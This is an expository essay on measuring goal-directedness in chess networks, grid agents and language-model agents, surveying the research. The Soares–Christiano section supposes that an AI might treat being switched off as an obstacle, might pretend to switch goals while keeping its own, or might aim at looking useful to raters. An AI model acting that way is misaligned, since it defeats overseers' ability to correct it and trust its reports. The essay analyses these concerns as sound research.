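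The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on them and got similar results, and they could read off the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. But the last layers favoured safer moves. The right move was usually a check or a capture, often with a sacrifice to follow, and in 68 per cent of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move. When the researchers altered the numbers in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had failed before and to fail 129 that it had solved.

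Leela wasn't trained to be this cautious in such positions. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces its training examples on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93 per cent of the search went to the right move. They think that such positions probably never came up in training, and that the network carried over a habit that helps it in ordinary games. In much the same way, people still have a taste for sugar where it is plentiful.

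*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in another Leela network. White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. The network assigns that move a probability of 29 per cent and a pawn capture 36 per cent. Lin and colleagues trace this to too much weight on defence around one of White's own pawns. This is a single position, but it fits the pattern that Sandmann and colleagues found in thousands.

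On the unless-prevented reading, "the network wants checkmate" is false in these positions, because nothing outside the network stops it from choosing the checkmates. The claim is closer to true of the whole engine. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela recovers the solutions to forgotten puzzles when it has enough time to search.

Networks that play without search also seem to cope with a narrower range of starting positions. Mészáros and colleagues trained one to imitate Stockfish and tested it on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row but keeps the aim of checkmate. The network chose Stockfish's top move in 23 per cent of these starting positions, against 56 per cent of ordinary positions. That comparison exaggerates the problem, since many first moves are about equally good, and 89 per cent of its choices were among Stockfish's top ten. But in full games of Chess960 it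 adapted less well than engines that search. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports a bigger drop for a similar network, which is rated 2750 in standard chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960. An engine that searches has less trouble because it works out the consequences of each move from the rules, wherever the pieces start.

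## A shape moving through a maze

Researchers needed thousands of puzzles and access to every number inside Leela's network to find out what it was doing. But most people who say that a thing "wants" something have only watched it move, like Heider and Simmel's viewers, who called a cardboard triangle a bully. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) showed in *Agents and Devices* how to make that kind of judgement by calculation. They moved a yellow triangle one cell at a time through a small grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. From the path alone, they calculated how likely it was that the triangle was heading for a balloon rather than just reacting to what was in front of it.

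"Agents and Devices" calls a thing that pursues a goal an agent and a thing that merely reacts a device. A device description gives a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent description names a goal, and the observer works out which moves would achieve it. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves, so the triangle had no hidden goal to discover, and the calculation shows only which description fits the path better.

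### Scoring two descriptions

Each description gives a probability to every path that the triangle could take. Suppose the agent description gives the actual path a probability of one in a hundred, and the device description gives it one in a thousand. The path then favours the agent description by ten to one. If the observer thought both descriptions equally likely beforehand, the probability that the triangle is an agent is

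P(agent | path) = Mg / (Mg + Md)

where Mg is the probability of the path under the agent description and Md is its probability under the device description. In this example it comes to 91 per cent.

To calculate Md, Orseau and colleagues assume that a device's next move depends only on its last move and on the cell in front of it. Four possible last moves and six kinds of cell (wall, empty, and the four balloons) make 24 situations. A device has a habit for each, such as turning left when it has been moving up and meets a wall. There are 4^24 possible sets of habits, nearly 300 trillion. The observer doesn't know which set the device has, so in each situation all four moves start out equally likely. If the device has made the same move all n times it has been in a situation, the probability that it will make that move again next time is (n + 1)/(n + 4). This probability rises from 1/4 at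 the start to 2/5 after one time and 1/2 after two.

To calculate Mg, they assume that an agent wants one of the four balloons, each with probability 1/4, and takes a shortest route to it except when it makes a mistake. The observer doesn't know how often the agent makes mistakes, so the calculation averages over every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent. If the agent makes T moves without a mistake, and only one move was right at each step, this average is 1/(T + 1).

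For example, suppose that the triangle goes 20 cells straight along a corridor to the magenta balloon, and the other three balloons are behind it. Then

Mg = 1/4 × 1/21 = 1/84

Md = 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 20/23 = 1/1771

and the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 95 per cent. (The other balloons add almost nothing to Mg, because every move would have been a mistake for an agent that wanted one of them.) Both descriptions do far better than guessing each move at random, which would give this path about one chance in a trillion.

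### Circles, walls and balloons

Because the probabilities are so small, Orseau and colleagues report their negative natural logarithms. A lower score is better, and a description that scores 1 lower than another makes the path about 2.7 times as probable. Guessing at random among four moves adds 1.39 to the score per step.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
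| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| A slow route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

For the straight path the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. Since e^6.85 is about 944, the odds are 944 to 1 that the triangle is an agent, a probability of 99.9 per cent.

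The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the agent description still fit its path much better. Orseau and colleagues explain that this balloon is hard to reach. Something that only reacts to the next cell would be unlikely to get there, even by a wandering path.

The formula divides all the probability between the two descriptions, so even when both are useless, it gives most of the probability to the slightly better one. For the random path, it makes it 92 per cent likely that the triangle is a device, although 100 random guesses would score 138.6, which is better than either description. The 92 per cent is therefore not good evidence that the triangle follows a rule.

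Orseau and colleagues think it is no longer tempting to say that the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls" once somebody points out that "when there is a wall in front, turn right" covers everything it does. They may be right, but their calculation didn't test this. The only goals it included were the four balloons, so it never compared the device description with "avoid walls".

The choice of agent description can reverse the result. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round before reaching it and went to the green one. An agent with a single fixed goal would have to make a great many mistakes to move like this, and that description scored 92.14, against 64.49 for a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change its goal, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, its score dropped to 30.30. The same path now clearly fitted an agent,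 where before it had clearly fitted a device. Allowing the goal to change also makes the description suit people better, since they change their minds. Okasha complained that Nagel's tests didn't allow for this.

### The toy car again

The wind-up car from the kitchen would go straight down the 20-cell corridor if it were pointed at the balloon. The calculation uses only the path, so the car would get the same 95 per cent probability of being an agent as a dog that took the same path.

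If a wall blocks the corridor after ten cells and a side passage leads round to the balloon, the dog takes the passage. If the car presses against the wall for ten moves, the formulas favour the device description by about a million to one. So the method distinguishes the car from the dog only if the observer happens to see them meet an obstacle.

### A stone, a thermostat and AlphaGo

Orseau and colleagues also discuss three of Dennett's examples without calculating anything. One is a thrown stone, which follows a parabola. Newton's laws give this curve directly. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows that curve rather than another, so someone with this theory would have to add the explanation separately.

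A thermostat is a borderline case. The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting", and both predict the same behavior on an ordinary day.

The last example is the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat leading Go players. This network plays well even without searching ahead. A device description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thing can therefore deserve an agent description even if it only reacts to the current position. But the short description is less accurate. Leela's network also plays well without search, yet it sometimes finds a checkmate and then drops it, whereas "it wants to win" would predict that it plays the checkmate.

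### Does everything maximize something?

If we lengthened the list of goals to include every possible goal, some goal would fit any path perfectly. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), shows how to construct one. He was answering an argument about advanced AI. According to this argument, a very intelligent system will avoid choices that are certain to leave it worse off, so it must act as if it were maximizing the expected value of some score, called utility, and therefore it must be pursuing a goal. Shah objects to the last step, because we can define

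U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Whatever the system does, it scores 1 at every step, and no other behavior would score higher. A robot that only twitches maximizes this utility function perfectly, and so does a rock.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out that others had made this observation before Shah. An even shorter version is that if a system values every outcome at zero, every action is as good as any other, so this "goal" is consistent with all behaviour. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces this version to work by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng around 2000.

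The unless-prevented reading had the same problem with the animal that fell off a cliff, because any actual outcome could take the place of Y. Shah's U shows that adding the mathematics of rational choice doesn't solve the problem. U also can't be used to predict behavior, because an observer can't write it down without already knowing what the system would do in every situation.

### A penalty for complicated goals

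One answer is to treat complicated goals as less likely from the start. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as a maximizer. For the twitching robot, a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" is very short. A program that models the world, calculates U for each possible action and picks the best would be longer and predict nothing extra.

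On the grid, choosing one of four moves takes 2 bits, so writing down a device's habits for all 24 situations takes 48 bits. Choosing one of four balloons takes only 2 bits, though the observer also needs a map and a method for finding short routes. Shah's U would need the same 48 bits of habits plus an instruction to score each move by them. If that instruction takes 10 bits and each bit halves a description's prior probability, the device description starts out 1,024 times more likely than U. No path can change this ratio, because both descriptions predict the same moves.

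In their general theory, Orseau and colleagues use a penalty of this kind for devices and suggest it for goals. It gets rid of U, but the result then depends on choices that the observer makes, such as which programming language to use when measuring a program's length. Defenders of the penalty reply that switching languages changes the length by at most a constant, since a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other. That constant matters little if we watch the triangle for a million steps, but a path of 25 steps contains at most 50 bits, and a translator could easily be longer.

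Another difficulty is that a long enough device description can contain a planner. If the observer's language can express any program, it can express "find the shortest route to the magenta balloon" as a rule from inputs to outputs. Describing an agent as a device therefore never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing slow programs too, which would count against a device description that contains a planner. But then everything might look like an agent, because the planning in agent descriptions would not be penalized. They suggest correcting for this by counting the length of each goal twice, but nothing in the system's behaviour makes counting it twice better than counting it three times.

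The best model of a system also depends on what the observer knows and can calculate. In a comment on the reply, Shah points out that for many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal. He asks whether they should worry that their laptops will take over the world. His *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. "It wants to win" was a good model for someone who knew nothing else about the program, but someone who knew that it had learned by playing against itself could also predict that it would cope badly with unfamiliar tactics, such as standing still to turn invisible.

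An observer who is right to call a laptop an agent can therefore also be right to call it a device after reading the manual. This is fine if "wants" is only a tool for prediction, as Dennett thought, but less satisfactory if the word is supposed to tell us something about the laptop itself.

### Would it have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that requires an experiment and relies less on the observer's sense of simplicity. It describes agents as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently.

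Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. Three times out of four it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. An experimenter can then change the arrangement:

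| Arrangement | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese on the left nine times out of ten | 30% | 70% |
| Cheese still mostly on the right, but the mouse slips three times out of four | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants cheese, and has had enough trials to learn about the change, should switch to the left in both altered arrangements. The slippery floor is the more revealing test, because a mouse with a fixed habit of heading for the side with more cheese would also switch when the experimenter moves the cheese, but on the slippery floor it would keep choosing right and mostly miss.

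Kenton and colleagues contrast this with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as anything could, but if the pipe were wider, the rock wouldn't grow. They criticise Orseau and colleagues' method because it considers only what a system actually does, and so may mistake such a rock for an agent. The toy car in the corridor is a similar accident. Kenton and colleagues also object that the method gets little information when few actions are possible. If a mouse goes left or right only once, a single bit describes what it did, and attributing a goal to the mouse can't shorten that description.

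A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test because it wouldn't adapt if its actions had different effects. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known that the heater would cool, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent. They treat trained networks similarly. The training process passes because retraining would produce a different network, but a finished network usually fails because it won't adapt to a change in what its actions do.

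Including a thing's makers in the test seems to turn it into a test for function. A plumber who cuts a plug to fit a pipe would have cut a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the plug and the plumber together pass. We learn what the plug is for, but not whether it will do anything about a leak. To predict how the thermostat itself will behave tonight, we have to leave its designers out of the test.

Only one of Shah's two noughts-and-crosses programs passes this test, the one that works out its moves from the rules. *E. coli* probably fails, unless somebody can show that a single cell changes its rule for tumbling when longer runs up the gradient stop benefiting it.

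### How much better than chance?

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead gives a numerical score for how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

An agent that pursues a goal may do so well or badly, so they consider every level of success that it could achieve. For each level they take the most random behaviour that reaches it, in order to assume nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its skill. They then pick the level that best predicts the actual choices and calculate

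score = average of [ln(probability that the goal model gave to the choice made) − ln(1 / number of options)]

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it nine times out of ten. The best-fitting goal model gives the cheese side a probability of 0.9. The average log probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or −0.33. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The goal model therefore does better than guessing by 0.37 nats, out of a possible 0.69.

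| How often it goes towards the cheese | Score in nats |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

The score measures evidence. If nine of the mouse's first ten choices are towards the cheese, the total is 3.7 nats. Since e^3.7 is about 40, those choices are about 40 times as likely if the mouse has the goal as they are by chance. If only 60 per cent of its choices were towards the cheese, it would take almost 200 choices to provide as much evidence.

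A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its choices are just as predictable and just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues say that anyone who finds this odd can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance. They also prove that the score is always zero for anything the system can't affect, so a mouse scores zero for any goal about the weather.

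One test of the measure used a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where a program has to reach a corner while wind blows it towards a cliff. As the program's moves became more random, its score fell towards zero. Its score for reaching the target also fell when it played as well as possible but the target grew from one square to four, because more ways of moving would have succeeded. For the same reason, the box of gas got almost no credit for spreading out evenly.

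However, the score stayed high when the goal was chosen as part of the measurement. The program was heading for the nearest squares of the target, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the official one, as in the example of Millie and her milk.

They prove that if a system's choices can affect one thing only through another, the system scores at least as high for the nearer thing as for the further one. So if swimming affects the bacterium's energy supply only through the galactose it meets, the bacterium's score for energy can't be higher than its score for galactose. An observer who always picks the goal with the highest score will therefore tend to pick means over ends, even for a creature that cares only about the ends.

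MacDermott and colleagues exclude goals like Shah's U by leaving the system's own actions off the list of things it might want to affect. If actions were on the list, anything that followed a fixed rule could get the highest possible score for doing what it does. They therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. As with the balloons, the observer has to choose the list. If the mouse wants water and the observer leaves water off the list, the mouse may get a low score however purposefully it behaves.

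The measure also covers only the circumstances in which someone has observed the system. The two noughts-and-crosses programs would get the same score until the rules changed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from spurious ones.

### Acting well in an imagined world

All these methods assume that the observer knows what world the system is in. A man who walks north to find a bakery that is actually to the south would seem bad at getting bread. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, let the observer choose the system's beliefs as well as its goal. The observer imagines a world that the system might believe it is in and an event that counts as success there. If no other way of behaving would make success more likely in that world, the observer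 may treat the system as having that belief and that goal. Walking north makes sense in a world where the bakery is to the north, so the observer may treat the man as wanting bread and believing that he is in that world.

They prove that every system has such a description, although they expected readers to think that only special systems could. The description may be trivial. For example, all behaviour is equally good in a world where success is impossible. They also prove that some imagined world makes a system's behaviour the *only* best behaviour exactly when the system is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing after the same history. A system that chooses by coin toss doesn't qualify because, if its behaviour is best, heads and tails must be equally good, and always choosing heads would do just as well.

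The result changes if the system has a poor memory. Suppose a driver needs the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether he has passed one. If he always turns off, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never turns off, he misses both. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he takes the right one a quarter of the time, which is the best he can do. McGregor and colleagues cite a version of this problem as a case where behaving randomly can be uniquely best. *E. coli* has four seconds of memory and tumbles at random, but its unpredictability alone shouldn't disqualify it from having a goal.

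McGregor and colleagues also found that, if nothing limits the system's memory or reasoning, an observer can always update the system's supposed beliefs by adding what the system has just sensed and, unexpectedly, the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded. An ordinary observer of the same events would leave that assumption out. Someone on a desert island should act on a similar assumption if she throws a bottle with a message into the sea every day and never learns whether anybody has found one. If she wants only one rescue, today's bottle matters only if nobody has found the earlier ones, so she should act as if they were all lost, even if she would bet that one of them has arrived. For a system with limited memory or reasoning, updating the beliefs in this way isn't always allowed.

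Many combinations of belief and goal can fit the same behaviour, so McGregor and colleagues don't claim to find the one a system really has. They see this as a strength, because Dennett's stance is something an observer chooses to take. They also leave open whether a "true" agent needs something more. Searle could cite their theorem to support his complaint that "as if" beliefs are everywhere.

### Agency as a matter of frame

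Abel and colleagues reach a more general conclusion using four conditions for agency from earlier work in philosophy and biology. An agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer makes, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

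The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example of how hard it is to place the boundary. When a person uses a stick, the stick may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The source of an action seems easier to identify, since a bird flapping its wings is obviously different from a wall falling when a wrecking ball hits it. But Kenton and colleagues note that their method depends on which variables the observer puts in the model.

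The triviality objection applies to goals too. We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C has the goal of setting the room to 20°C, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. An observer needs some principle to rule these out, such as a preference for simple goals.

Adaptation is the most interesting case because Kenton and colleagues' test depends on it. When the mouse on the slippery floor learns to go left, we say it changed its rule. But we could instead write one long rule specifying what the mouse will do after every possible series of trials. Under that description, the mouse followed the same rule throughout and so did not adapt. To apply the test, the observer must first decide which changes in behaviour count as a change of rule.

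Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave an exact definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. Physicists, who also use the term "reference frame", have an exact rule for relating one frame to another, but nobody has yet given such a rule for agency. For example, a passenger on a train may be at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and physicists can use their rule to convert one speed to the other.

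Abel and colleagues also call the observer's choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. An observer who allows the yellow triangle to change its goal reaches a different verdict from one who doesn't. But the path is more than 10^26 times as probable under the agent description that allows a change of goal as under the one that forbids it. That is a good reason to prefer the description that allows it, and predictions about the triangle's next path could provide another. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power might be a principle for choosing frames.

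Other choices depend on what the observer needs to know. If a faulty heater starts to cool the house in January, the householder should draw the boundary around the thermostat alone and expect a cold night. The manufacturer, who wants to know whether next year's thermostats will work with the new heaters, should include the designers within the boundary.

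## Language-model agents that carry out tasks

A language-model agent's goal is usually written in plain English, whereas anyone watching the yellow triangle had to guess its goal from its path. A language model is a neural network that continues a text. Programmers turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser, and running it in a loop. They write a task into the prompt, which is the text the model starts from. The model writes an action, a program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next action. If the task is to book a flight to Lisbon, it seems natural to say that the agent wants to book one.

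In 2023, Nate Soares proposed that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He adapted an example from Yudkowsky, in which nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start talking about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

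Soares's standard is stricter than the unless-prevented reading, under which an ordinary blender can still count as wanting to blend when it is empty or unplugged. Soares would expect a blender with wants to deal with an empty jug or a loose plug.

Soares also claimed that wanting and skill at long tasks are more or less the same thing. At the time, people were saying that language models had turned out not to want much, and asking when those who had expected goal-seeking AI would change their minds. Soares answered that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that both weaknesses had the same cause. He argued that a long task in the real world keeps running into surprises, and a system that changes its target at every surprise will never reach its original target. A system that succeeds therefore has to keep coming back to the same target.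 He thought it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for a system to succeed at such tasks without more wanting.

A system can't avoid all this by writing out a complete plan at the start, for a reason Soares had explained earlier. Suppose a biologist plans ten experiments, each with four possible results, and each result affects what she should do next. A complete plan would need 4^10 branches, or about a million, and she would have to interpret results that never occur. Running one experiment, looking at the result and thinking again takes far less work.

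He added that the target needn't be the one the system's makers trained it towards, just as people want sweets although evolution selected them for leaving descendants. A system that is good at getting round obstacles might then treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

### Changing the goal by changing the prompt

Paul Christiano replied that language models already pass this test, and that passing it shows much less than Soares needs. If someone asks a model how to achieve X, it suggests a way, and if something goes wrong, it suggests a workaround. With the right tools, it often achieves X. But if the user replaces X with Y, the model works just as well towards Y. It may only be good at working out which actions lead to which results.

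Christiano thought the argument used "want" in two senses. In one step, an AI that completes a long task wanted to complete it, more or less by definition. In the next, an AI that wants something will undermine the tests and safety measures that get in its way. A model that follows its prompt wants something in the first sense, but wanting in the second sense requires a goal that the user can't easily change or check.

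If the airline cancels the flight, an agent that wants to get its user to Lisbon in either sense will look for another. The two senses predict different behavior if the user then changes the destination to Rome. An agent that wants Lisbon only because the prompt mentioned it will start looking at flights to Rome. An agent with the more worrying kind of want would keep trying to get the user to Lisbon, or perhaps pretend to have switched.

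A defender of Soares answered that Soares had written about wanting, not about hidden or uncontrollable wanting. On the defender's view, an agent that wants what its prompt tells it to want still wants something, and whether people can see and control its wants is a separate question for later. This division is sensible, but it leaves Soares without an answer to the people he was addressing. As Christiano pointed out, they had never denied that a model could follow a prompt. They meant that models didn't seem to have preferences of their own that persisted across conversations.

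(Christiano does expect future systems to want things in a stronger sense. He thinks a system that gets high reward in many different settings is likely to want reward, or something that regularly went with reward in training. He doubts that the length of the tasks has much to do with it.)

Other critics distinguished being able to pursue a goal from having one. A novelist can work out how a villain might poison a reservoir without wishing anybody harm, because her planning serves the goal of finishing a book. One of Soares's supporters replied that such examples show only that someone can plan for an outcome without wanting it. They don't show that anyone can plan without wanting anything, since the novelist still wants to finish her book.

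The critics could accept that about novelists but deny that it applies to assistants. Planning can be a routine that a system runs on request and then stops. An assistant that books the flight may have no further goal that the booking serves. To show that it has one, an observer would have to find something the assistant works towards under many different prompts, including some that give it no reason to.

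### The model or the whole system?

Some of the disagreement arises because people are describing different systems. The model alone takes in text and produces text, and it may have no more interest in Lisbon than a calculator has in the bill it adds up. Together with the prompt, the tools and the loop, it forms a system that keeps looking for flights until it has booked one. Both descriptions can be right, as they were for the thermostat with and without its designers.

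One of the commenters compared the model to an employee who thinks only about today's work, under a manager who thinks about next year, in a firm that pursues a long-term goal the employee doesn't share. He imagined training an AI for a six-month project by having a person rate each hour of its work for how much it seems to help. The AI might then aim to do things that look useful to the rater, and the project could still succeed. He thought the agents of 2023 were reasonably safe because people wrote the prompts and the loop, understood why they worked, and could read the model's intermediate reasoning. He warned that this might stop being true if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning.

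Finding no goal in the model alone shouldn't reassure anyone who has to deal with the whole agent. A firm can clear a wood to build a car park although nobody who works there dislikes trees. Where the goal is located matters more to someone who wants to change what the agent does. If the goal is in the prompt, rewriting the prompt is enough, but if training has put it into the model, it will carry over to every system built from that model.

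### What has happened since 2023

Soares began from the premise that AI was poor at long tasks, but AI has since become much better at them. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of three and a half minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, roughly 270 times as long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

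If Soares was right, agents should now show much more wanting than they did in 2023. The time horizons alone can't confirm this, because they measure whether a model finished a task, not how it handled obstacles. A model could finish a 16-hour task by knowing the field so well that it meets few surprises. The horizons fit Christiano's view equally well, since METR tells the models what to do.

One commenter gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 an AI could write novels that blind judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If so, he was 85 per cent confident that an AI "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Together these give about a 60 per cent chance of an AI that writes novels this well and has no more wants than GPT-4. The date has passed, but METR's tasks are mostly in software and don't measure novel-writing. The people arguing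 also never agreed on how to measure "tool-like". Someone objected that nearly the whole disagreement was about what that word meant, and that science was a long way from defining it precisely. The commenter replied that if nobody could say what wanting would look like, it was hard to see how any evidence could change their minds. He suggested asking a group of researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things.

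He also expected most of the agency of real systems to come from the loop and the prompts around the model. Since then, developers have trained models with reinforcement learning on programming and other long tasks, so more of the agency now probably comes from the model itself.

### How hard does a model try?

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a tendency to use one's resources and abilities for a given goal, and score it as

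score = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A model that does no better than chance scores 0, and a model that does as well as it can scores 1, even if it isn't very good at the task.

In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can out of two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure any block as often as it likes. Each measurement is typically off by a tenth of the block's height. With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17.4 but averages only 16.6. It beats the random average by 1.6 centimetres when it could have beaten it by 2.4, so its score is 1.6 / 2.4, or 0.67.

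Everitt and colleagues gave a model each part of the task separately to find out what it could have done. They asked it only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. Then they simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. They did the same for harder tasks, such as splitting the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In one version, the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted with a passage from Wikipedia.

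The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks. Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, especially when gathering information. Every model measured a block fewer times when finding its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once and got readings of up to 11.32 centimetres, more than the height of any block in the task. It wrote that it should probably measure them again, but it did not, and it built a poor tower.

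On the unless-prevented reading, Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't want the best tower, because it didn't take a second measurement even though nothing external prevented it. That seems too strict, since many people who want to pass an exam don't check their answers. The score handles such cases better because it allows for partial effort.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and in a similar order on a test where a tower fell and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. One model did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed well below what it could do.

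A low score may also reflect a competing goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, which could lead the models to stop measuring. Everitt and colleagues point this out, and say they measured only how far models pursue the goal in the prompt. So Christiano can't tell from the score whether a model has goals of its own, although a consistent shortfall across many prompts might be a reason to look for them. The models tested are also old now. The researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies.

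### Looking for goals inside the network

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, made an early attempt to measure goal-directedness from a network's internals. They started from the idea that a goal-directed system does well when only a few outcomes earn a reward, which requires planning several steps ahead. They trained a classifier to distinguish systems optimized for such sparse rewards from other systems. If the classifier assigns a probability p that a system was optimized for sparse rewards, the system's goal-directedness score is p / (1 − p), so a probability of 80 per cent gives a score of 4.

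The first tests used small artificial worlds with ten places and four possible moves from each. The best single clue that a system was pursuing a reward was that it seldom stayed where it was.

As a substitute for sparse rewards in language models, they trained copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on solutions to mathematics problems. One copy learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each solution, another from ten tokens chosen at random, and another from a single token. The classifier used the numbers computed inside each copy as it processed text. On a second set of problems, it put the three copies in the right order and correctly classified the copy that had learned from every token more than 70 per cent of the time.

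So a network's internals carry traces of how it was trained, but it is much less clear that these traces have anything to do with goals. In the small worlds, a sparse reward forces a system to look ahead, but learning to predict one random token of a solution requires no more looking ahead than learning to predict them all. Xu and Rivera call their results preliminary.

A later experiment seems to show that this approach cannot work. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the groups were in different places. They then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from all of its weights, and the classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets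 of weights can produce the same behaviour.

The last part is true and easy to check. Doubling every weight in one layer of a linear network and halving every weight in the next changes all the weights but leaves the output the same. But Rajcic and Søgaard describe their networks as linear, and multiplying a linear network's layers together shows exactly where it divides the points. An even simpler method is to give each network points from both tasks and see which ones it sorts correctly. The information was therefore in the weights, and the classifiers failed to extract it.

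### A map in the model's head

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, a text picture of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares.

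On grids with no inner walls, the model always chose a best move, but in dense mazes it did so only 67 per cent of the time. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This shows modest plasticity and is evidence against the model following a habit such as "go right".

The results were less tidy when the grid included a key. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from games that keys mean progress. Such a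 tendency falls well short of a plan, but it would mean that the prompt isn't the only thing that sets the model's targets.

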